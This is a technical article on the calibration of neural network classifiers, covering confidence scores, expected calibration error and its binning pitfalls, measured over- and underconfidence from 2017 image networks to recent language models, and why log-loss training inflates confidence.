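# Overconfident neural network classifiers and the recalibration of their confidence scores

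## Confidence scores, calibration and how calibration is measured

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or scans into diagnoses. With each answer it outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people usually read as the probability that the answer is right. A hospital may accept a diagnosis when the confidence is high and pass the scan to a doctor when it is low, but this works only if about 95% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.95 are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that large networks of that time were right clearly less often than their confidence implied. Much of the work since then concerns recalibration, which means correcting a trained network's scores with a function fitted on held-out data (labelled examples kept out of training).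 Judging any such correction requires measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is difficult.

### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

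softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a network outputs logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, "cat", with a confidence of 0.66.

Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the confidence scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling all three leaves the answer at "cat" but raises the confidence to 0.86. Two networks can therefore give the same answer for every input, and so be equally accurate, but with very different confidence. Softmax turns any logits, even those of an untrained network, into positive numbers that sum to one. Whether a confidence of 0.66 reflects how often such answers are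 right has to be tested on data.

### What it means for scores to be calibrated

A network is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

A network is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. It is overconfident if its average confidence is above its accuracy, and underconfident if it is below. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. It also depends on the population of inputs, so a network can be calibrated on one hospital's scans but not on another's.

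This definition involves only the probability of the chosen class. A stricter one requires that, among all inputs that receive the same probability vector, each class must be the true one as often as its entry in the vector. If a network outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes on every input, and the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the top-class probability is perfectly calibrated but the other two are each wrong by a factor of three.

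*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that outputs 50% for a benign tumour, 10% for an aggressive cancer and 40% for a long list of other conditions. A doctor would care very much whether the 10% is accurate, but top-class calibration concerns only the 50%. The paper therefore also uses a per-class measure, which checks the probability of each class separately and averages over classes.

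Most published results concern the calibration of the top class only. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe this condition as slightly weaker but more practical than calibration of all the class probabilities. With a thousand classes, testing the stricter condition would require many inputs that share the same thousand probabilities, and in practice hardly any two do. The weaker condition can also be enough for a system that only compares the confidence with a threshold to decide whether a person should check the answer, at least if all wrong answers are about equally bad.

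### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The reliability diagram is the standard way to plot calibration. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy, the share of right answers, on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie along the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above it. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace these plots back to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920 to check rain forecasts.

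The expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence|

An invented test set of 1,000 predictions shows the arithmetic.

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
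|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | | | | ECE = 0.065 |

On the reliability diagram these are three points below the diagonal, with the middle one furthest from it. Guo and colleagues point out that a plain diagram doesn't show how many predictions each point represents, which here is 600 for the right-hand point and 100 for the left-hand one. They also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters. In this example it is 0.10.

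ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy but not their direction, so it cannot by itself establish that a network is overconfident. That requires the diagram, or the average confidence and overall accuracy. In the example, these averages are 0.865 and 0.80. Their difference, 0.065, equals the ECE only because confidence exceeds accuracy in all three groups. If the middle group had been right 90% of the time, its gap would still be 0.10 and the ECE still 0.065, but average confidence and overall accuracy would agree to within 0.005.

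### Log loss, Brier score and refinement

Two older measures of predicted probabilities do not use bins. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over examples. For the picture that got 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the log loss is 0.42 if it shows a cat and 1.42 if it shows a dog. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, with the true class counted as 1 and the others as 0. When there are only two outcomes, the squared difference for one of them is enough, and the examples below use that.

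In expectation, both scores are lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. Let an event have true probability q and let the forecast be p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only at p = q. For log loss, the expected score is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is zero only at p = q, and the curve rises on both sides of that point. Log loss penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. If the event happens 80% of the time, a forecast of 0.80 has an expected Brier score of 0.160 and an expected log loss of 0.50. A forecast of 0.99 raises the expected Brier score to 0.196 and nearly doubles the expected log loss to 0.93, and a forecast of exactly 1 makes the expected log loss infinite.

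Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, and networks train on them, usually on log loss. Minderer and colleagues note that this guarantees calibration only at the minimum of the loss and with unlimited data, and real training meets neither condition.

A proper score measures both calibration error and refinement error. To separate them in the Brier score, group the predictions by their score s, and let a be the share of cases in a group where the event happens. The average Brier score in the group is (s − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaged over groups, the first term is the calibration error, in squared form, and the second is the refinement error. The refinement error is small when the scores separate cases with different outcomes, so that a is near 0 in some groups and near 1 in others. It does not depend on the value of s assigned to each group. Part of it may be irreducible,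 since some inputs are ambiguous for any classifier.

For the 1,000 predictions above, with "the answer is right" as the event, the split compares as follows with two alternatives.

| Scores | Calibration error (squared) | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 (as output) | 0.005 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 (corrected) | 0 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

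The last row is a constant forecast of the base rate. The network is right 80% of the time, so a confidence of 0.80 on every answer is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check first. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a set of images that are half dogs and half cats, where a constant output of 0.5 is calibrated. The constant forecast ties with the corrected network on ECE, but its Brier score is worse than even that of the overconfident network, which at least gives riskier answers lower confidence.

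Recalibration can improve only the first column. A function whose only input is the score gives two cases with the same score the same output, so it cannot separate them any better than the network did, and it can do harm by merging scores that used to differ. For this reason, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ranks recalibration methods by their effect on the Brier score and not by ECE.

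ECE may still be useful because miscalibration can have little effect on the Brier score. In the table, refinement makes up about 97% of the network's Brier score, so removing the miscalibration completely lowers the total only from 0.147 to 0.142. When two different networks are compared, the one with the lower Brier score may just be more accurate. People who want to know whether a confidence of 0.95 can be taken at face value need the calibration part by itself, which is hard to estimate.

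### How binned ECE misleads

Without bins, ECE is the average of |P(correct | confidence = p) − p| over all predictions. Estimating it directly would require many predictions with exactly the same confidence, but a network's outputs are real numbers that almost never repeat. Binning avoids this problem by treating nearby scores as equal, but the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

The ECE can understate miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 450 predictions at confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at confidence 0.58, all right. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, an edge at 0.55 separates the groups, and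 the ECE rises to 0.465.

That set is artificial, but Kumar and colleagues show that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can never raise the measured calibration error above its unbinned value. For any choice of bins, there is some distribution of data on which the binned error is zero and the unbinned error is at least 0.49. They also looked for the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took a network with an accuracy of 64.3%, recalibrated it on 20,000 held-out images, set the bin edges with another 5,000 and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins, a common choice, the measured calibration error was about 0.02, and with finer bins it was at least twice as high. (Their main measure is the root of the mean squared gap, but they report the same pattern for ECE.) The published calibration error of a recalibrated network may therefore be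 half the real error or less.

Errors also cancel between classes, because ECE pools them all. A network that is overconfident about dogs and underconfident about cats can still have a low ECE. Nixon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They corrected the scores with histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin in held-out data. After the correction, the ordinary ECE was 0.0070, but the average of the ECEs computed for each class was 0.0212.

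Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each, so chance has a larger effect on ECE. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.80, the number of correct ones will rarely be exactly 80. The observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.04 and differs from 0.80 by about 0.03 on average. ECE uses absolute values, so differences above and below do not cancel across bins, and with bins like this one a perfectly calibrated network has an ECE of around 0.03. With 10,000 predictions per bin, the figure falls to about 0.003. This bias is always upward and is largest when there are few predictions, as there may be among cases for which a system shows its user a warning.

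Kumar and colleagues put the total bias of the squared error at about B/n, where B is the number of bins and n the number of predictions. Meteorologists had already developed a correction that subtracts from each bin's squared gap an estimate of what chance contributes, a(1 − a)/(m − 1), where a is the observed accuracy in the bin and m the number of predictions in it. If the 100 predictions at 0.80 turn out to be right 84 times, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is about 0.0014, so almost nothing remains. Kumar and colleagues proved that the corrected estimate needs far fewer examples, a number that grows with the square root of B rather than in proportion to B. The correction accounts only for chance, not for cancellation inside a bin, so it is best suited to networks whose outputs already take a limited set of values.

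ECE also depends on where the bin edges are placed. Equal-width bins are the usual default, but most networks give the bulk of their answers a confidence near 1, so one or two bins typically determine the ECE and the rest are nearly empty. The alternative is to choose edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Nixon and colleagues compared the two schemes by ranking several recalibration methods, all applied to one network trained on CIFAR-10, with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. If the number of bins did not matter, the correlation between the rankings would be 1. It was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width ones, so they recommend equal-count bins. Even with equal-count bins, however, which method ranks best depends to a fair degree on the number of bins, which papers often mention only in passing.

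### Distance from calibration and smooth ECE

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) argues that the unbinned ECE is itself the wrong target, apart from the problems of estimating it. If two inputs are equally common, and one never belongs to the positive class while the other always does, a forecast of 1/2 for both is calibrated and has an ECE of 0. If the forecasts then shift to just under 1/2 for the first input and just over 1/2 for the second, the ECE jumps to almost 1/2, because each score now identifies its input and the correct scores would be 0 and 1. For these shifted forecasts, the measured ECE is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because 1/2 lies in the middle of a bin, but about 1/2 with an even number, because 1/2 is then a bin edge.

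As a replacement, they propose the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them calibrated. In the two-input example this distance is tiny, because a tiny change returns the scores to 1/2. In the example of Nixon and colleagues it is at most 0.03, because moving every score to 0.55 is enough to calibrate them. Those same 1,000 predictions have an ECE of 0.003 with ten bins and 0.465 without bins.

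Kumar and colleagues treat the unbinned ECE as the true error, which binning understates. But Błasiok and colleagues argue that the unbinned ECE is itself likely to overstate the problem, especially for neural networks, whose scores differ from input to input as in the two-input example. Both are right about the quantity they chose. The distance from calibration seems more sensible for a person who reads a confidence off a screen and cannot tell 0.52 from 0.58, since it treats a score that is off by 0.03 as a small error. The unbinned ECE matters more for an automatic rule with a threshold at 0.55, because the answers just above the threshold can differ completely in accuracy from those just below it.

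*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing calibration distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on every large problem. Good approximations are feasible when the full distribution of the data is known. Practical measures instead use only scores and outcomes, and are designed to stay within known bounds of the distance.

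Smooth ECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran, is one of these. It replaces the bins with a moving average, so no prediction can fall on the wrong side of a bin edge. For each prediction, it subtracts the confidence from the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not). At every point on the scale from 0 to 1, it then adds up these differences, giving the most weight to predictions whose confidence is close to that point. The weights follow a bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that predictions near the ends of the scale keep their full weight. Smooth ECE is the total area between the curve of these weighted sums and zero.

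A free choice of width for the bell curve would bring back the problem with the number of bins. The smooth ECE is therefore defined as the measured error at the width where the error equals the width itself. There is exactly one such width, because the error can only fall or stay level as the width grows. A simple search finds it, so users have no setting to adjust. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the smooth ECE always lies between half the distance from calibration and twice the square root of that distance. For the 450 wrong and 550 right predictions, it is about 0.10.

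The difference is smaller on less contrived data. In Błasiok and Nakkiran's opening illustration, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and smooth ECE is 0.138 ± 0.016. The main benefit of smooth ECE is that it does not jump when someone changes a setting. Bins are still better in some cases, such as Błasiok and Nakkiran's example of Finnish rain forecasts that came only in multiples of 10%, where each value forms a natural bin. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes the smooth reliability diagram for leaving out refinement, after finding that smooth plots made it much harder to compare two recalibration methods that lose different amounts of refinement.

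There are many other calibration measures, some with nearly the same name. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns of a second "smooth ECE", which uses a fixed width of 0.01 and averages the outcomes, whereas the first averages the differences. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proposes adding a little random noise to the logits before computing the error.

None of these has replaced binned ECE. Błasiok and Nakkiran attribute its continued use partly to convenience, since anyone can read it off a reliability diagram. Papers that report "ECE" may compute it differently, however. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. A difference of one percentage point between papers that bin differently may come from the binning alone.

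## How overconfident networks have been, from 2017 to today

In 2005 neural networks were among the best-calibrated classifiers. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that some learning methods systematically distort probabilities. Naive Bayes, for instance, treats the features of an input as independent even when they are not, which pushes its probabilities toward 0 and 1. Neural networks and bagged decision trees (averages of many trees, each fitted to a different sample of the data) showed no such bias. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) gave a presentation of the same title to the American Meteorological Society, which covered seven learning methods and seven problems, with 2,000 models per problem. The same two methods were the best calibrated. These networks were small, and the tasks had only two classes.

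### The deep networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues found that the much deeper networks of 2017 were no longer well calibrated. Their main example uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, classified 55% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 4.85%. ResNet-110, with 110 layers, classified 72% correctly but had an ECE of 16.53%. Its reliability diagram showed overconfidence, with an average confidence of about 89%.

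"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) reports the ECE of 19 combinations of network and dataset before any correction, and it was typically between 4% and 10%. The table shows some of these combinations. Its last column is the test error minus the ECE. If every bin is overconfident, this is the error rate that the average confidence implies.

| Network | Data | Test error | ECE | Error implied by confidence |
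|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5% | 16.8% |
| ResNet-152 | House numbers | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| TreeLSTM | Film reviews, two classes | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

ResNet-110 had an ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 16.5% on CIFAR-100, but it made about four times as many errors as its confidence implied on CIFAR-10, compared with two and a half times as many on CIFAR-100. A low error rate limits how large the ECE of an overconfident network can be. Average confidence cannot exceed 1, so it cannot exceed accuracy by more than the error rate, which was only 6.2% on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about the two datasets with an ECE below 1%, the house numbers and a set of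 Reuters news articles. The networks made very few errors on both, and relative to those errors the ECE was comparable to that on other datasets.

Overconfidence also appeared in a text network whose task had only two classes, like the tasks of 2005. The TreeLSTM in the last row is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence step by step, and it classifies reviews as positive or negative.

There is less evidence that older networks were better calibrated. LeNet was the only older design in the comparison, and its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 3.0%, close to the deep networks' 3.3% to 4.6%. The large difference was on CIFAR-100. In separate experiments, however, Guo and colleagues also found that ECE rose as they made a network deeper or wider.

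### Image classifiers that were both accurate and well calibrated

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that calibration did not consistently worsen as accuracy increased. On ImageNet, three recent families were both highly accurate and well calibrated compared with the networks of 2017. One of them, BiT, is an enlarged ResNet, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the image. The other two, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them without relying on such filters. All three families were also better calibrated than AlexNet, the less accurate network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

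Most of the models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary test images. Larger models in a family also tended to have a higher ECE, as in 2017, but the increase was small compared with the drop in error rate. In one comparison of two Vision Transformers, the larger one's error rate was 7.6 percentage points lower (11.8% versus 19.4%), while its ECE was 0.7 points higher (0.017 versus 0.010). At equal accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models, and changing the size of a BiT model could not eliminate the difference.

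The new families had also learned from far more data. Their developers first trained them on a large general collection of images, a step called pretraining, and then on ImageNet. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. They first applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, so that general overconfidence or underconfidence would not hide other differences. In order of increasing pretraining data, the ECE was then 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for a small BiT model and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a larger one. More data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration. Longer pretraining had a small effect on calibration. In the larger model, it raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028 while lowering the error rate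 from 23.2% to 17.6%.

Minderer and colleagues concluded by elimination that architecture was a major determinant of calibration, since neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families. But the families also differed in other parts of their training, and no experiment changed only the architecture. Minderer and colleagues speculate that calibration depends on how a network treats spatial structure.

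A statistical bias also weakens any claimed trend between accuracy and ECE. Chance inflates binned ECE less for accurate networks, because outcomes vary less when almost all answers are right. Among BiT models after temperature scaling, ECE rose or fell almost linearly with error rate, depending on the number of bins. Minderer and colleagues therefore compared models on accuracy and ECE together. The models that no other model beat on both measures were mostly the same under every variant of ECE, and the model families compared similarly under log loss and the Brier score.

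### Underconfident image classifiers

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) examined three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and used reliability diagrams to show that they were underconfident. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.77, which corresponds to an expected error rate of 23%, compared with an actual rate of 14%. The pattern was the same with 15, 25 and 50 bins.

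Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be the safer error in medicine. But a hospital that passes low-confidence scans to a doctor would pass on more than it needs to if its network were underconfident.

They also state that their results contradict the finding of Minderer and colleagues that accuracy and calibration improved together. However, the Vision Transformer was comparatively well calibrated in both studies, and the conflict concerns newer networks that the earlier study did not include. The conflict also largely disappears after temperature scaling, which lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Most of ConvNeXt's error was therefore general underconfidence that a single number could correct. After scaling, ConvNeXt, the more accurate network, was also slightly better calibrated, as the 2021 results would suggest.

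One possible cause of this underconfidence is label smoothing, which sets the training target for the true class slightly below 100% and spreads the rest over the other classes. In the 2021 study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was strongly underconfident and was the only model family trained with label smoothing. Minderer and colleagues also trained networks with different amounts of label smoothing and confirmed that it lowers confidence.

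Something similar may have happened in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. They don't share an architecture or a pretraining method, since ConvNeXt is convolutional, while BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images. The amount of pretraining data is also an unlikely cause, because the Vision Transformer in the same study was pretrained on a similar amount. A plausible common factor is some other part of the training procedure, such as label smoothing or heavy alteration of the training images. Hekler and colleagues list regularization and data augmentation among the possible causes but tested none of them.

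On ImageNet, Minderer and colleagues found the best calibration in network families that do not use convolutions, but this result did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues took two pretrained convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two pretrained transformers (BEiT and a Vision Transformer), replaced the last layer of each and trained them further on four medical datasets. These contained 780 breast ultrasound images, about 10,000 images of skin lesions, more than 5,000 chest X-rays of children and about 109,000 retinal scans. On all four, the convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

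Hekler and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that convolutional filters suit medical images because diagnosis often depends on fine local detail and the images follow a standard format. The amount of data may also matter, since ImageNet has over a million labelled training images and the breast dataset has 780 images in all. With so few test images, chance adds a good deal to the ECE, so the breast result means little by itself, but chance is less likely to have produced the same pattern on all four datasets.

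### Language models and the probability of an answer option

A language model also computes logits, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If a prompt lists four answers and asks for a letter from A to D, the model's probabilities for those four tokens can be rescaled to sum to one and treated as the output of a four-class classifier. The model can also write that it is "90% sure". Nothing in the architecture requires this written number to match the probability of the answer token, so the two kinds of confidence need to be measured separately.

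The best-known early evidence on answer probabilities is a pair of reliability diagrams for multiple-choice exam questions in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model's confidence scores closely matched its accuracy. After post-training, they were clearly less well calibrated.

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in which training a model to follow instructions and please human raters tends to harm its calibration. They measured the calibration of three models. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, returns only probabilities for given answers, which the company describes as calibrated. The other two, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, are general language models with openly available weights. All three answered the same questions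 without worked examples, and the two open models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

| ECE | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among options, 22 datasets pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes/no questions | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes/no labels in one request | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average over 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

When Gemma-4-E4B chose among options, its average confidence was 0.936 and its accuracy 72.8%. The difference, 0.208, equals its ECE, so practically all its bins were overconfident. It made about four times as many errors as its confidence implied, the same ratio as for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Qwen3.8-27B is also instruction-tuned but was less overconfident, so instruction tuning alone does not produce a calibration error of this size. Gemma-4-E4B is the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters to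 Qwen3.8-27B's roughly 28 billion, but the two differ in much besides size, and one pair cannot establish a trend.

Jev's lead over Qwen3.8-27B depends on how the results are combined. Three large datasets supply 63% of the pooled answers, and when every dataset counts equally, as in the last row, the two models are level. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets with a choice among options, mostly where its accuracy was low. Its highest ECE was 0.279, on a set of short texts labelled by emotion, where its accuracy was 58.5%. The labels in that set come from hashtags and are often unreliable, so some of the measured overconfidence may come from correct answers that the labels mark as wrong.

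For yes/no questions, the ECE compares the probability of "yes" with how often "yes" is true. The form of the question can change the direction of the error, even within one model. On single questions, Jev gave "yes" too low a probability, averaging 0.465 when "yes" was true in 51.8% of cases, and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.405. When one request asked about many labels, such as which of 28 emotions a comment expresses, all three models gave "yes" too high a probability. Jev's average was 0.209, although only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it cannot take into account that usually only one or two of the 28 emotions apply.

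A model with a low ECE on a public test may also be less well calibrated on new questions. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Jev was right on 94.3% of those that require calculation and 91.3% of the others, even though its maker lists arithmetic among its weaknesses and both open models did worse on the calculation questions. Deußer and colleagues consider it most plausible that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, but they could not confirm this. If it did, Jev's ECE of 0.025 on MMLU is weak evidence of how well calibrated it is on unfamiliar exam questions.

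### Confidence stated in words

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies the confidence that vision-language models express in words. These models take images as well as text, and in this study they reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives results for MMMU-Pro, which has questions with images from many academic subjects, and MathVision, which has math problems with diagrams.

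| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |

Most of these errors are far larger than those of any image classifier above, and the calibration curves show that they come from overconfidence. If GPT-4.1 was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence was about 0.97 on both tests, even though its accuracy fell from 65% to 43%. In that case, users could not tell from its average confidence that the second test was harder.

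OpenAI's o3 was much better calibrated. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its average confidence was at least 0.69 on MMMU-Pro and at most 0.67 on MathVision. Its stated confidence was therefore lower on the harder test, as it should be. o1 was almost as accurate as o3 on MMMU-Pro but had an ECE five times as high, so greater accuracy does not explain o3's advantage. However, even o3 had an ECE of 0.242 on MathVista, another test of mathematical reasoning with images.

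Xuan and colleagues attribute the better results of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to use images within their reasoning. But even with this ability, o4-mini had an ECE 3.7 times that of o3 on MMMU-Pro and 2.9 times on MathVision. Both models also come from OpenAI, so other features of their training could be responsible. The evidence on written reasoning in general is also mixed. The reasoning version of Kimi-VL had a lower ECE than the ordinary version on MMMU-Pro (0.433 against 0.492) but a higher one on a test of factual questions about images (0.476 against 0.421).

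The format of a question had a large effect on calibration. On IsoBench, which presents the same problems as images or as text, the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B in mathematics was 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. The text versions were easy for the models, and a model that almost always gives high confidence is nearly calibrated when it is almost always right. The low ECE with text may therefore be due only to the ease of those versions, rather than to confidence scores that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

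All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. The study has no models or tests in common with that of Deußer and colleagues, so comparing the two cannot show whether a given model's stated confidence is worse than its answer probabilities.

### Overconfidence by type of model

"Modern networks are overconfident" was a fair summary of the measurements in 2017. It now holds for only some kinds of model.

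| Type of model | Usual error before correction |
|---|---|
| Deep image networks of 2017 | Overconfident, ECE typically 0.04 to 0.10 and up to 0.17 |
| Vision Transformer, MLP-Mixer and BiT on ImageNet | Slight overconfidence |
| ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet | Underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt |
| Language models choosing among options | From slight to strong overconfidence, ECE 0.03 to 0.21 |
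| Vision-language models stating confidence in words | Mostly strong overconfidence, ECE often above 0.25 |

Lowering every confidence score would improve calibration for ResNet-110 or Gemma-4-E4B but worsen it for ConvNeXt on ImageNet. Anyone who deploys a classifier therefore has to measure whether it is overconfident or underconfident on held-out data from the intended task.

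## Why training makes confidence exceed accuracy

Training on log loss produces overconfident networks, even though log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, because training lowers the loss on the training examples. A large network can classify nearly all of them correctly, and the ideal confidence for a set of answers with no errors is 1. The network makes errors on new inputs, so the same confidence is too high there.

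### What doubling the logits does to the loss

Take an invented two-class network that gives every answer with the same gap m between its two logits. A right answer has a log loss of log(1 + exp(−m)), and a wrong one costs m more. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the average is

log loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) + e·m.

Suppose the network gets every training image right and 90% of test images. Both accuracies stay the same when its logits double.

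| Logit gap | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| 4.4 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.452 | 0.088 |
| 8.8 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.880 | 0.100 |

The training loss falls with every doubling while the test loss rises. On the training images e is 0, which leaves only the first term of the formula, and that term keeps falling as m grows. On the test images e is 0.1. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, which is when the network is calibrated. Well beyond that point, each unit of m adds almost 0.1 to the test loss.

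### Why the weights never settle

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyzed this process for a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the input's features. They assume separable data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. They train the classifier by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Under these conditions, the training loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit as training continues.

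If some set of weights separates the data, moving any weights slightly in its direction lowers the loss on every example. The loss is therefore not flat at any finite weights. Gradient descent with small enough steps can converge only to weights where the loss is flat, so the weights never converge.

The logits grow slowly, however. Each training example changes the weights in proportion to one minus its confidence, which is about exp(−m) once m, the margin between the correct class's logit and the others, is large. As a result, m reaches about log t after t steps, so doubling the logits reached after 1,000 steps takes roughly a million steps.

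In this setting, the length of the weight vector affects only the confidence, and its direction determines the answers. The direction slowly turns toward the one whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly an increase in length with a slow rotation. Long training can improve the answers while it inflates the confidence, and Soudry and colleagues point out that it may be worth continuing even when the loss on held-out data is rising.

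Their results extend to deep networks only in a restricted setting. Real training also stops after a finite time and often regularizes the weights, so the logits grow large but stay finite.

### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues looked for design choices associated with overconfidence in deep networks. On CIFAR-100, they varied the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer and the width of a 14-layer ResNet. Expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width, although even the smallest networks had some calibration error. They explain that a larger network can reach a lower training loss, and once it classifies the training examples correctly, it lowers the loss further by becoming more confident.

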